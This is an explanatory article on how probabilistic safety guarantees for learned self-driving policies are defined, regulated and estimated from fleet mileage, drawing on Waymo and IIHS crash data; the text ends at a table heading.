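# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned driving policies: why they are hard to obtain and how they are approximated

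## What a probabilistic guarantee for a driving policy states

A driving policy is the rule by which an automated car turns what it knows about its surroundings into its next action, or into a path for the next few seconds. Engineers once wrote such rules by hand. To make a learned policy, they train a neural network on recorded human driving, by trial and error in a simulator, or often both. A probabilistic safety guarantee states that a policy's chance of failing stays below some number under stated conditions, where a failure might be any collision or only a fatal one. Regulators and manufacturers both want such guarantees, but the failure rates that matter are very low. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles, and nobody can determine a rate that low by inspecting a neural network's weights or from a few months of test driving. Statistics,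 simulation and mathematical proof can each produce something like a guarantee, but their assumptions differ so much that readers need to check closely what each one states.

### A left turn as a decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) models an unprotected left turn as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical framework for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. In this turn, no signal holds back the other traffic, another car approaches along the cross street, and a pedestrian may step onto a crosswalk.

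An MDP describes a situation by its state, which here consists of the position, speed, lane and intended route of everyone at the junction. In each state the car chooses an action: brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. Transition probabilities give the chance of every possible next state, given the present state and the action, because the pedestrian may hesitate and the other driver may speed up a little. The car also receives a reward, which is a number, at each step. In the left turn it gets 1 for completing the manoeuvre, a penalty for a collision, and a small penalty for every step to discourage unnecessary delay.

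The policy π maps each state to an action. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way to find a good policy without writing it by hand. The software drives the turn repeatedly, and after each batch of attempts an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. Formally, the algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected return E[R(τ)], where τ is one test run, a drive through the scenario from start to finish. The return R(τ) = Σ γᵗrₜ sums the rewards rₜ at each step, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

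A Markov decision process (MDP) assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. This fits a car's physics well enough, but it fits people less well, since whether another driver gives way may depend on whether the car crept forward a few seconds ago, which the present state may not record. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, considered the MDP framework problematic for driving for this reason, and a guarantee computed inside an MDP has the same problem.

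### Learned policies in current vehicles

Several companies now have learned policies on public roads. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the car's trajectories. Waymo trains the model partly by RL in simulation, and a separate onboard layer checks its trajectories. The fleet had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

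Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so a human has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence assembled for European approval, describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Tesla adds reinforcement learning to this imitation, and its June 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. Tesla also runs some taxis without supervision. In July 2026, its head of AI put their total at more than 380,000 miles, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026).

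The chip maker Nvidia supplies driving software to other manufacturers. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, it pairs an end-to-end network, a single learned system that runs from sensor data to driving decisions, with a conventional safety system. Nvidia also trains its open driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with reinforcement learning (RL) after the initial training. The ride-hailing company Bolt has picked Nvidia's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, with data collection to start in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, 2026). The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end systems and plans a pilot in Tokyo with Nissan and Uber from late 2026. A policy without hand-written rules can also be trained without RL. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that comma.ai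 trained from human driving data inside a simulator and deployed in a driver-assistance product.

Companies that use RL usually apply it after imitation learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the common order as imitation followed by a refinement stage in which RL is one option among several. With imitation alone, small errors add up and carry the car into positions that human drivers rarely get into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. How much RL adds at full scale remains an open question. According to *OPTED* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated practical RL refinement of end-to-end models at the scale that superhuman driving would need. *OPTED* works around this by training a "teacher" policy with RL in a simplified simulator without camera images, then training the camera-based network to learn from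 the teacher. The policy π in a present-day guarantee is therefore typically trained by imitation and then adjusted with some amount of RL, often with a separate checker attached.

### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee for such a system has this form:

*With confidence 1−δ over the test sample, the probability that policy π fails in one unit of driving is at most ε, for conditions drawn from distribution D, in the real world or in a model M.*

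If p is the true failure probability of π under D, this can be written as Pr[p ≤ ε] ≥ 1−δ. The inner probability, p, is how often the car fails, and the outer one, Pr, is how often a tester who repeated the whole test with a fresh sample each time would get a correct bound. The tester computes ε from the data, so ε varies between repetitions while p stays fixed.

A claim that omits any of these parts can still sound like a guarantee. Some claims don't make clear what counts as a failure. Tesla ran over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities and reported no safety-critical events. It also reported that the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, which leaves about 77 that it did not pass. The same drives therefore contain no failures or dozens, depending on which event one counts. Sometimes the claim omits the failure rate. Tesla credits version 15 of its software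 with a 25-fold drop in critical driver interventions, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that the company does not give the baseline, so the new rate is unknown.

The symbol π has to cover everything that controls the car, in the version that will be deployed. In a supervised system, that includes the human driver. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision figures, so those figures describe the car and driver together and give little idea of how the network would perform alone.

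D is the easiest part to overlook, because an average over many miles doesn't look conditional on anything. Tesla's dashboard separates collision rates by class of road, but it does not control for weather, traffic density, time of day, or how often the car met unprotected turns and construction zones. Tesla also warns that drivers may choose to switch the system on in easier places. Even a fair average can hide a high risk in rare conditions. If freeway roadworks make up one mile in a thousand, and a car crashes there a thousand times as often as elsewhere, its overall crash rate is only about double its rate elsewhere.

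In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they drove into work zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Its record of 200 million miles did not settle whether the cars were safe in freeway work zones, and could not have done so without separate figures for those conditions.

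A guarantee can also apply to either the real world or a model M, which may be an MDP with a few thousand states or a simulator that generates whole streets. A failure probability in M describes only M, and applying it to the road requires a separate argument that M gets the relevant events right. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) says that the developer Waabi reports a 99.7% "realism score" for its simulator, which measures how closely a car's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road, and that Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, wants proof of realism before any regulator relies on simulated tests. That order seems right, but a simulator could match ordinary driving almost perfectly and still be wrong about the one encounter in a hundred million miles that kills someone, and this error would hardly change a score for overall agreement. Waymo,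 which simulates on an enormous scale, similarly concedes that driverless operation reveals situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

People often confuse ε, the bound on the collision probability, with δ, the allowed probability that the test gives a wrong bound, partly because both are often reported as percentages close to 100. If a tester calls a car "99% safe" on left turns, this could mean that ε = 0.01, so up to one turn in a hundred ends in a collision, which would be very unsafe. It could also mean that δ = 0.01 and ε is one in a million. In that case, the tester's method gives a correct bound in at least 99 of 100 repetitions, and the car might be very safe. More data can bring ε closer to the true collision probability p and make δ smaller, but only a better policy lowers p.

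δ also carries no information about how wrong a wrong bound is. If twenty companies each publish a bound at exactly 95% confidence, one of the twenty will be false on average. It might be off by a factor of two or of a thousand, and nothing in the method reveals which company has it.

The mix-up also occurs in research papers. Bouton and colleagues require a probability of at least 0.9999 that the car completes its left turn without a collision, and they call this threshold, which is 1−ε in the notation used here, a "confidence level". Their guarantee has no δ because they calculate the probability from a known model instead of estimating it from a sample. Other authors use "confidence" for a degree of belief. They start with a prior belief about p, update it on the data, and report how strongly they now believe that p lies below ε. This Bayesian confidence depends on the prior and can differ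 from 1−δ on the same data.

### Four claims that sound alike

A company might support the claim that a driving policy is safe with a high average reward, a low observed crash rate, a bound on the failure probability, or a proof that no failure can occur in a model, but none of these can substitute for another.

RL optimises average reward, which can favour a less safe policy. In the left-turn example, suppose the reward is 1 for finishing, with penalties of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. A hasty policy that takes 20 steps and collides once in a hundred turns averages 0.99 − 0.01 − 0.20 = 0.78. A patient policy that takes 30 steps and collides once in a million turns averages about 0.70. RL with this reward would settle on the hasty policy, which crashes ten thousand times as often. Benchmark scores have the same weakness. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) presents a system with an RL-trained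 planner whose mean score is 93.57 on nuPlan, a test set built from real driving logs, where it beats a replay of the human drivers. That is a strong result, but no one can calculate a crash probability from it.

An observed crash rate measures crashes directly, but it can differ from the failure probability. Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. The observed rate is zero, but the failure probability is surely higher. A car that averaged one such collision per 793,000 miles would still have a 37% chance of producing this record, and a car with twice that collision rate would have a 14% chance.

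A statistician gets a bound from the same record by ruling out the values of p that would have made that record improbable. At any usual confidence level, the bound is higher than the observed rate, but it also applies to future driving, provided that driving comes from the same D.

Sometimes one can prove that no sequence of events in M ends in a failure, so ε is zero and there is no sample for δ to refer to. In the left-turn scenario that Bouton and colleagues study, hard braking is always a safe fallback. However, their model includes only one other car and one pedestrian, and it assumes that the self-driving car can observe which route everyone intends to take. It leaves out cyclists and drivers who signal a turn but go straight on. A proof in a crude model may be worth less on the road than a loose statistical bound from real traffic.

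### Converting between units

A failure probability means nothing until one knows what it is per. If each decision fails with probability p, given that none has failed before, the chance of at least one failure in T decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ,

which is close to pT as long as pT is small. T grows quickly in a car. Wayve's system has to process its sensor data ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. At that pace and at 25 mph a mile takes 144 seconds and 1,440 decisions. A policy that gets 99.99% of its decisions right, which sounds superb, would then fail in 13% of all miles.

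By the same formula, a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile, about the human rate for fatal crashes, requires a crash probability of no more than roughly 7 × 10⁻¹² per decision.

| Unit of driving (25 mph, 10 decisions a second) | Chance of failure at 10⁻⁸ per mile |
|---|---|
| One decision | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| A left turn of ten seconds | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One mile | 10⁻⁸ |
| One hour | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 12,000 miles, about a year for one car | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
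| 100 million miles | 0.63 |

The left-turn study's threshold, a collision probability of 0.0001 per turn, is less strict than it looks. A car that made ten such turns a day at exactly that risk would have a 31% chance of a collision within a year. The threshold is also about 140,000 times the table's figure for a left turn, but the two are not directly comparable, because the study counts every collision and the table assumes fatal crashes only.

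The table assigns the same risk to every decision, but in real driving most decisions on an empty road carry almost no risk, and a few seconds at a junction carry a lot. If p is the average risk per decision, pT is still an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, because that chance can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. Risk per decision is still hard to measure, because a collision usually results from a long series of decisions, and no single one of them is the failure.

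Converting between a per-mile rate and a per-hour rate also depends on speed. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile equals 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 mph and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on a freeway at 65 mph.

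## What regulators and safety standards ask of automated driving

A guarantee of the form Pr[p ≤ ε] ≥ 1−δ requires someone to choose ε and δ, and regulators have mostly declined to do so. Among the main legal texts, only the EU's contains a number, a death rate per hour, and using that number is optional. Several texts instead require the car to be as safe as a competent human driver, or automated cars to lower casualties overall. The most common requirement now is that the manufacturer write a safety case, which lays out claims about the car's safety with the reasoning and evidence for each, and convince an assessor that no unreasonable risk remains.

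### A death rate in a footnote

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The rules for driverless vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

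A footnote in EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation that "could be considered", based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. This is not a legal limit, and *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the guidance from the European Commission's research centre, calls it only an example. A manufacturer may use any metric, even a qualitative one, if it can show that the vehicle is at least as safe as comparable services. The manufacturer also chooses the comparison, such as taxis for a robotaxi or trucks for a vehicle that runs between hubs.

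The footnote doesn't specify a confidence level either. Manufacturers must report the "uncertainty of the results" when they apply for approval, but neither the footnote nor the guidance on it sets a limit on that uncertainty. A company could therefore read 10⁻⁷ as a target for its best estimate or for a 95% upper bound, and showing that the upper bound meets the target takes far more evidence.

The same regulation contains pass/fail tests in which probability plays no part. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above

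v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum braking (6 m/s² if everyone on board wears a seat belt), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds. A car that passes has shown that it can brake in time, which is worth knowing, but the test gives no idea how often it would fail to.

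In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for valet parking and left the footnote unchanged. A parking system, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h, must now avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path. Taken literally, this means ε = 0, but the authority checks it with a list of test scenarios, which provides much weaker evidence than a literal reading would require.

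### The numbers in one unit

The table compares the EU figure with road deaths in the United States, again at 25 mph. The US rates come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

| Figure | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per hour at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| EU footnote | 0.4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| US roads, 2013 | 1.09 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
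| US roads, 2023 | 1.26 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| US roads, 2024 (early estimate) | 1.20 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

These figures are for deaths. The rate of fatal crashes is a little lower because a fatal crash kills slightly more than one person on average.

At 25 mph the EU figure is about a third of the American rate. Some of that gap probably reflects safer European roads, since the Commission derived its figure from European data. The gap also depends on speed, because the EU figure is per hour. Below about 8 mph the EU figure is the less strict of the two, and a valet-parking car travelling at 5 mph could cause two deaths per 100 million miles and still meet it. Hours are a poor unit for slow vehicles, and Ciuffo and colleagues allow rates per kilometre or per trip instead.

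### Which human driver?

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted rules requiring an automated car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries including the United States and China can choose to turn into national law. Both cover cars that do all of the driving under set conditions, even if a person must take over outside those conditions, but neither covers driver assistance.

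The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The drafts describe the human driver as "competent and careful". Nobody has a crash rate for such a driver, because police record crashes but not how carefully everyone else was driving. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, summarises a proposed clarification in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The clarification treats the careful driver as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Members may vote on the full guidance in March 2027.

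The choice of benchmark can change the target a great deal. By NHTSA's count, about 30% of US road deaths in 2023 occurred in crashes that involved a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths, but not the relatively few miles driven drunk, lowers the rate from 1.26 to roughly 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate still includes people who were speeding or looking at their phones, so it is not the rate of a careful driver. Ciuffo and colleagues similarly argue that drivers in fatal crashes do not represent the average careful driver, and that a manufacturer that takes its threshold from fatal-crash data should correct for this.

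The benchmark should also match the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the car is designed for. A national average mixes rural highways with city streets, while a robotaxi may drive only on city streets. But the more closely a benchmark matches one city's streets in one kind of weather, the fewer human crashes there are to calculate it from. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that sufficiently detailed data may not exist and allow expert judgment in its place, though the comparison is then not really a measurement.

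Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Great Britain to be better than it would be without them. Vehicles could meet one aim without meeting the other. If automated cars mostly replaced trips by drunk drivers, casualties would fall even if the cars drove worse than a careful person. Conversely, cars that drive as well as a careful person could add casualties if they made many extra trips, some of them empty. The Act sets no probability or confidence level for either comparison. It became law in May 2024, and the government has said it plans to implement it in full in the second half of 2027.

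### Safety cases and the standards behind them

According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the UN rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, monitoring of cars in service, and the manufacturer's safety management system. Auditors inspect this system, which is the company's set of processes for finding and controlling risks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft has no single performance metric with a clear pass/fail cutoff.

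Voluntary industry standards largely determine what goes into a safety case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) briefly surveys them. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a program crash. Engineers list the hazardous events that a fault could cause and rate each event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause it, and how easily the people involved could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

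ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for hardware but not for software, which includes learned policies. At level D, random hardware faults should cause a dangerous failure less than once in 10⁸ hours. For software, the standard only has requirements on how to specify, write and test it. The standard attaches a confidence level to a rate in one case, when a company wants to reuse a component because of its good service record. At level D, the company must show fewer than 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour at 70% confidence, which takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A developer that retrains its driving policy every few weeks cannot accumulate that many hours on any one version.

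A learned policy can also cause a crash when nothing is broken, for example if the network mistakes a pedestrian in a costume for a signpost. ISO 21448 covers these "functional insufficiencies", including sensors that work poorly in fog, and is probably the more important of the two standards for learned driving. Developers must set their own acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and show that the car meets it.

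ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to components that use AI and gives guidance on arguing that they are safe. UL 4600 gives a structure for checking whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claims. Neither prescribes a crash rate, so a developer can follow all four standards without stating a failure probability for its policy.

A safety case for a learned policy is also harder to write because the network's decisions are hard to explain. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues the group's documents, Japan is concerned that outsiders can't see how such a system reaches a decision, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may not find the cause of an accident. If engineers can't argue from how the system works, more of the safety case has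 to rest on statistics, and the rules don't specify ε or δ for those statistics.

Monitoring after launch could fill some of the gap. At the same meeting, the European Commission presented warning signs that might be used in place of crashes, tested on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. By the best measure, distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is useful, but most of its alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

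### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

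Several replacements are in preparation. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. It also plans a rule on how to assess automated driving, which it expects to base on objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills. Such tests would resemble the EU's cut-in test more than a bound on crash probability. Holland & Knight (2026) quotes a letter in which the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, supports mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The UN template is another option. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country is expected to start incorporating an adopted template into its own rules, but may decline with a written explanation.

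| Text | Failure probability | Confidence level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | For hardware and reused components | 70%, for reused components | Voluntary, second edition 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Developer's choice | None set | Voluntary, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None set | None set | Voluntary, 2024 |
| UL 4600 | None set | None set | Voluntary |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative | None set | In force |
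| UN regulation | None set | None set | In force from late January 2027 at the earliest |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None set | None set | Law, not yet fully implemented |
| NHTSA | None set | None set | No specific safety rule, guidance under revision |

### Is safer than average safe enough?

Many of these texts draw on the idea that an automated car is acceptable once it causes less harm than human drivers do on average. The case for this rests mostly on the number of lives saved. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so making every car 10% safer would save about 4,000 lives a year. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compared introducing cars that were slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting for cars that were nearly perfect. Introducing the cars earlier saved more lives in most scenarios, partly because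 they improved with use.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600's first draft, objects that an average can hide harm that has moved from one group to another. Pedestrians made up about 18% of US road deaths in 2023, or 0.23 of the 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet of automated cars halved all other deaths but doubled those of pedestrians, who get little of the benefit, the total would still fall to 0.97, which is 23% below the rate for human drivers.

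This fleet might well pass in Europe, because the EU's definition of unreasonable risk refers to the overall level of risk for occupants and other road users combined. The regulation does forbid a car to prioritize its occupants' lives over those of people outside it, but that provision applies to how the car chooses to avoid a collision. A car could comply with it and still kill more pedestrians because its cameras detect them poorly in the dark.

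An average can also hide harms that human drivers rarely cause. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have known she was there. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its average crash rate did little to help the company. Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. In their view, a good fleet average should not excuse a company, just as a court would not accept thirty years of good driving as an excuse for running a red light.

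Kalra and Groves's argument doesn't really answer this objection, since it counts lives saved regardless of whose they are. But delaying deployment also harms people, including pedestrians. The obvious compromise is to set a separate limit for each group, so that a car has to be no more dangerous than human drivers to each of pedestrians, cyclists and its own passengers. This seems right in principle, but it makes the evidence harder to get. If pedestrians are 18% of deaths, a tester needs five to six times as many miles to observe a given number of pedestrian deaths as to observe that many deaths overall.

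## How many miles it takes to show a low crash rate

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, and a tester wants to know how high its failure probability could still be. If the true probability is ε per mile and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean record is (1−ε)ⁿ. The tester rules out every ε for which that chance is below 5%, and the highest value left is the 95% upper bound. More generally, n failure-free miles support the bound ε with confidence

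C = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ε).

The confidence C is the 1−δ in a complete guarantee. When ε is small, ln(1−ε) is approximately −ε, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so 95% confidence takes roughly 3/ε miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4.6/ε miles, only about 50% more, but making the target rate ε ten times lower multiplies the miles by ten.

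*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to road deaths. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Demonstrating the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at the same speed.

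The formula assumes that the software and the roads stay the same, and that one car's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But cars that run the same software can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). If failures cluster like this, a fleet's mileage is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

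### When the fleet does have crashes

No large fleet will avoid deaths forever, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to estimate a rate from the failures that occur. A fleet with x failures in n miles has an estimated rate of x/n. Chance moves x up or down by about √x, so the 95% interval is (x ± 1.96√x)/n, and its half-width as a fraction of the estimate is 1.96/√x. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths.

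A regulator may care less about the exact rate than about whether the car beats human drivers. Call the human rate H and suppose the car's true rate λ is 20% lower. The tester can claim an improvement with 95% confidence if x + 1.645√x is below nH, the number of deaths that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. If x equals its expected value nλ, this happens once

n = λ (1.645 / (H − λ))²,

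which is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance the car would cause 43 deaths on average and human drivers 54.

However, a test of 5 billion miles has a statistical power of only 50%, meaning that a car that really is 20% safer has a 50% chance of passing. It would fail about half the time because it would have more deaths than its average about half the time. For 80% power, 1.645 + 0.842 replaces 1.645 in the formula, and the distance rises to 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred-car fleet 518 years.

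| What the tester wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% below this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers. If it is only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 215 billion miles. If it is 80% safer, the formula gives about 177 million, which is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula treats the number of deaths as normally distributed, an approximation Kalra and Paddock recommend only when one expects more than 30 failures. An exact calculation for the 80% safer car, which allows for two deaths,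 gives about 580 million miles. A large robotaxi company can drive that far in a few years.

It's easier to show that a car is safer than human drivers if it is much safer, but the car's own failure rate gets harder to measure as the car improves. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes 96 failures, whatever the rate is, so a car with a tenth of the human death rate would have to drive 88 billion miles to reach that number. Showing that the next version was another 20% safer would take about 110 billion miles, even if engineers already knew the old version's rate exactly.

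Software engineers ran into this problem long before robotaxis. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not show that flight-control software met aviation's target of about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and testing that assumption takes about as long as testing the whole system. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that someone with no evidence other than n failure-free hours should put the chance of another n failure-free hours at only about one half. They doubted that mathematical proofs or good development practice could supply the missing evidence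 at aviation's target.

A low enough crash rate is easier to demonstrate for cars than for aircraft. Human drivers cause about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 300 times the aviation figure, and a fleet of several thousand cars accumulates driving hours quickly.

### Waymo's miles and an outside check

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo (2026), and by the end of June the total was 271.3 million. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, compared with 12.5 years for RAND's hypothetical fleet.

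In September 2026, Waymo published crash rates for these 271.3 million miles, driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own crash counts come from federally required reports and include crashes regardless of fault. Its human benchmark comes from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police.

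Waymo's rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's rate was 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21. Waymo's rates imply about 183 injury crashes, of which only three were serious or fatal.

Waymo chose this method itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, released one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name. They kept the incidents where the answer was "yes" or "maybe".

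That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.49, a ratio of 0.19, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period.

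These intervals account for chance but not for the researchers' judgment about which incidents to count. Of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents they classified, 25 were a clear "yes" and 39 a "maybe". The clear cases alone would give 0.5 crashes per million miles, while all 372 would give 7.4, well above the human rate. Counting every scrape would be unfair to Waymo, since human drivers don't call the police about scrapes, and counting the 39 doubtful cases already puts the company at a disadvantage. Still, the range from 0.5 to 7.4 is far wider than any of the confidence intervals.

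In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human one, at 3.60 per million miles against 3.48. Waymo's figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million, which is too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% over 16 million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. Another possible reason is that the human figures cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, where streets are probably more dangerous.

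Waymo's figures show an 82% reduction in injuries and IIHS's show 81%, but the two sources count injuries differently, and the differences happen to cancel out in the ratio. The injury rate Waymo reports for its own cars is more than twice the one IIHS gives, partly because IIHS left out cases such as someone who complained of pain and then left the scene. Waymo's human benchmark is also about two and a half times as high as IIHS's, and more than five times as high in San Francisco. Combining the less favourable figures, Waymo's rate for its own cars (0.67) and IIHS's rate for human drivers (1.49), lowers the reduction to 55%. That comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because it counts minor injuries that police records often miss for other drivers, but it gives some idea of how much the choice of benchmark could change the result.

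### What 271 million miles can certify

The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds, calculated from the published rates assuming that crashes occur independently at a constant rate. All rates are per 100 million miles. The first row covers the IIHS study's 50 million miles, and the other rows cover Waymo's 271.3 million.

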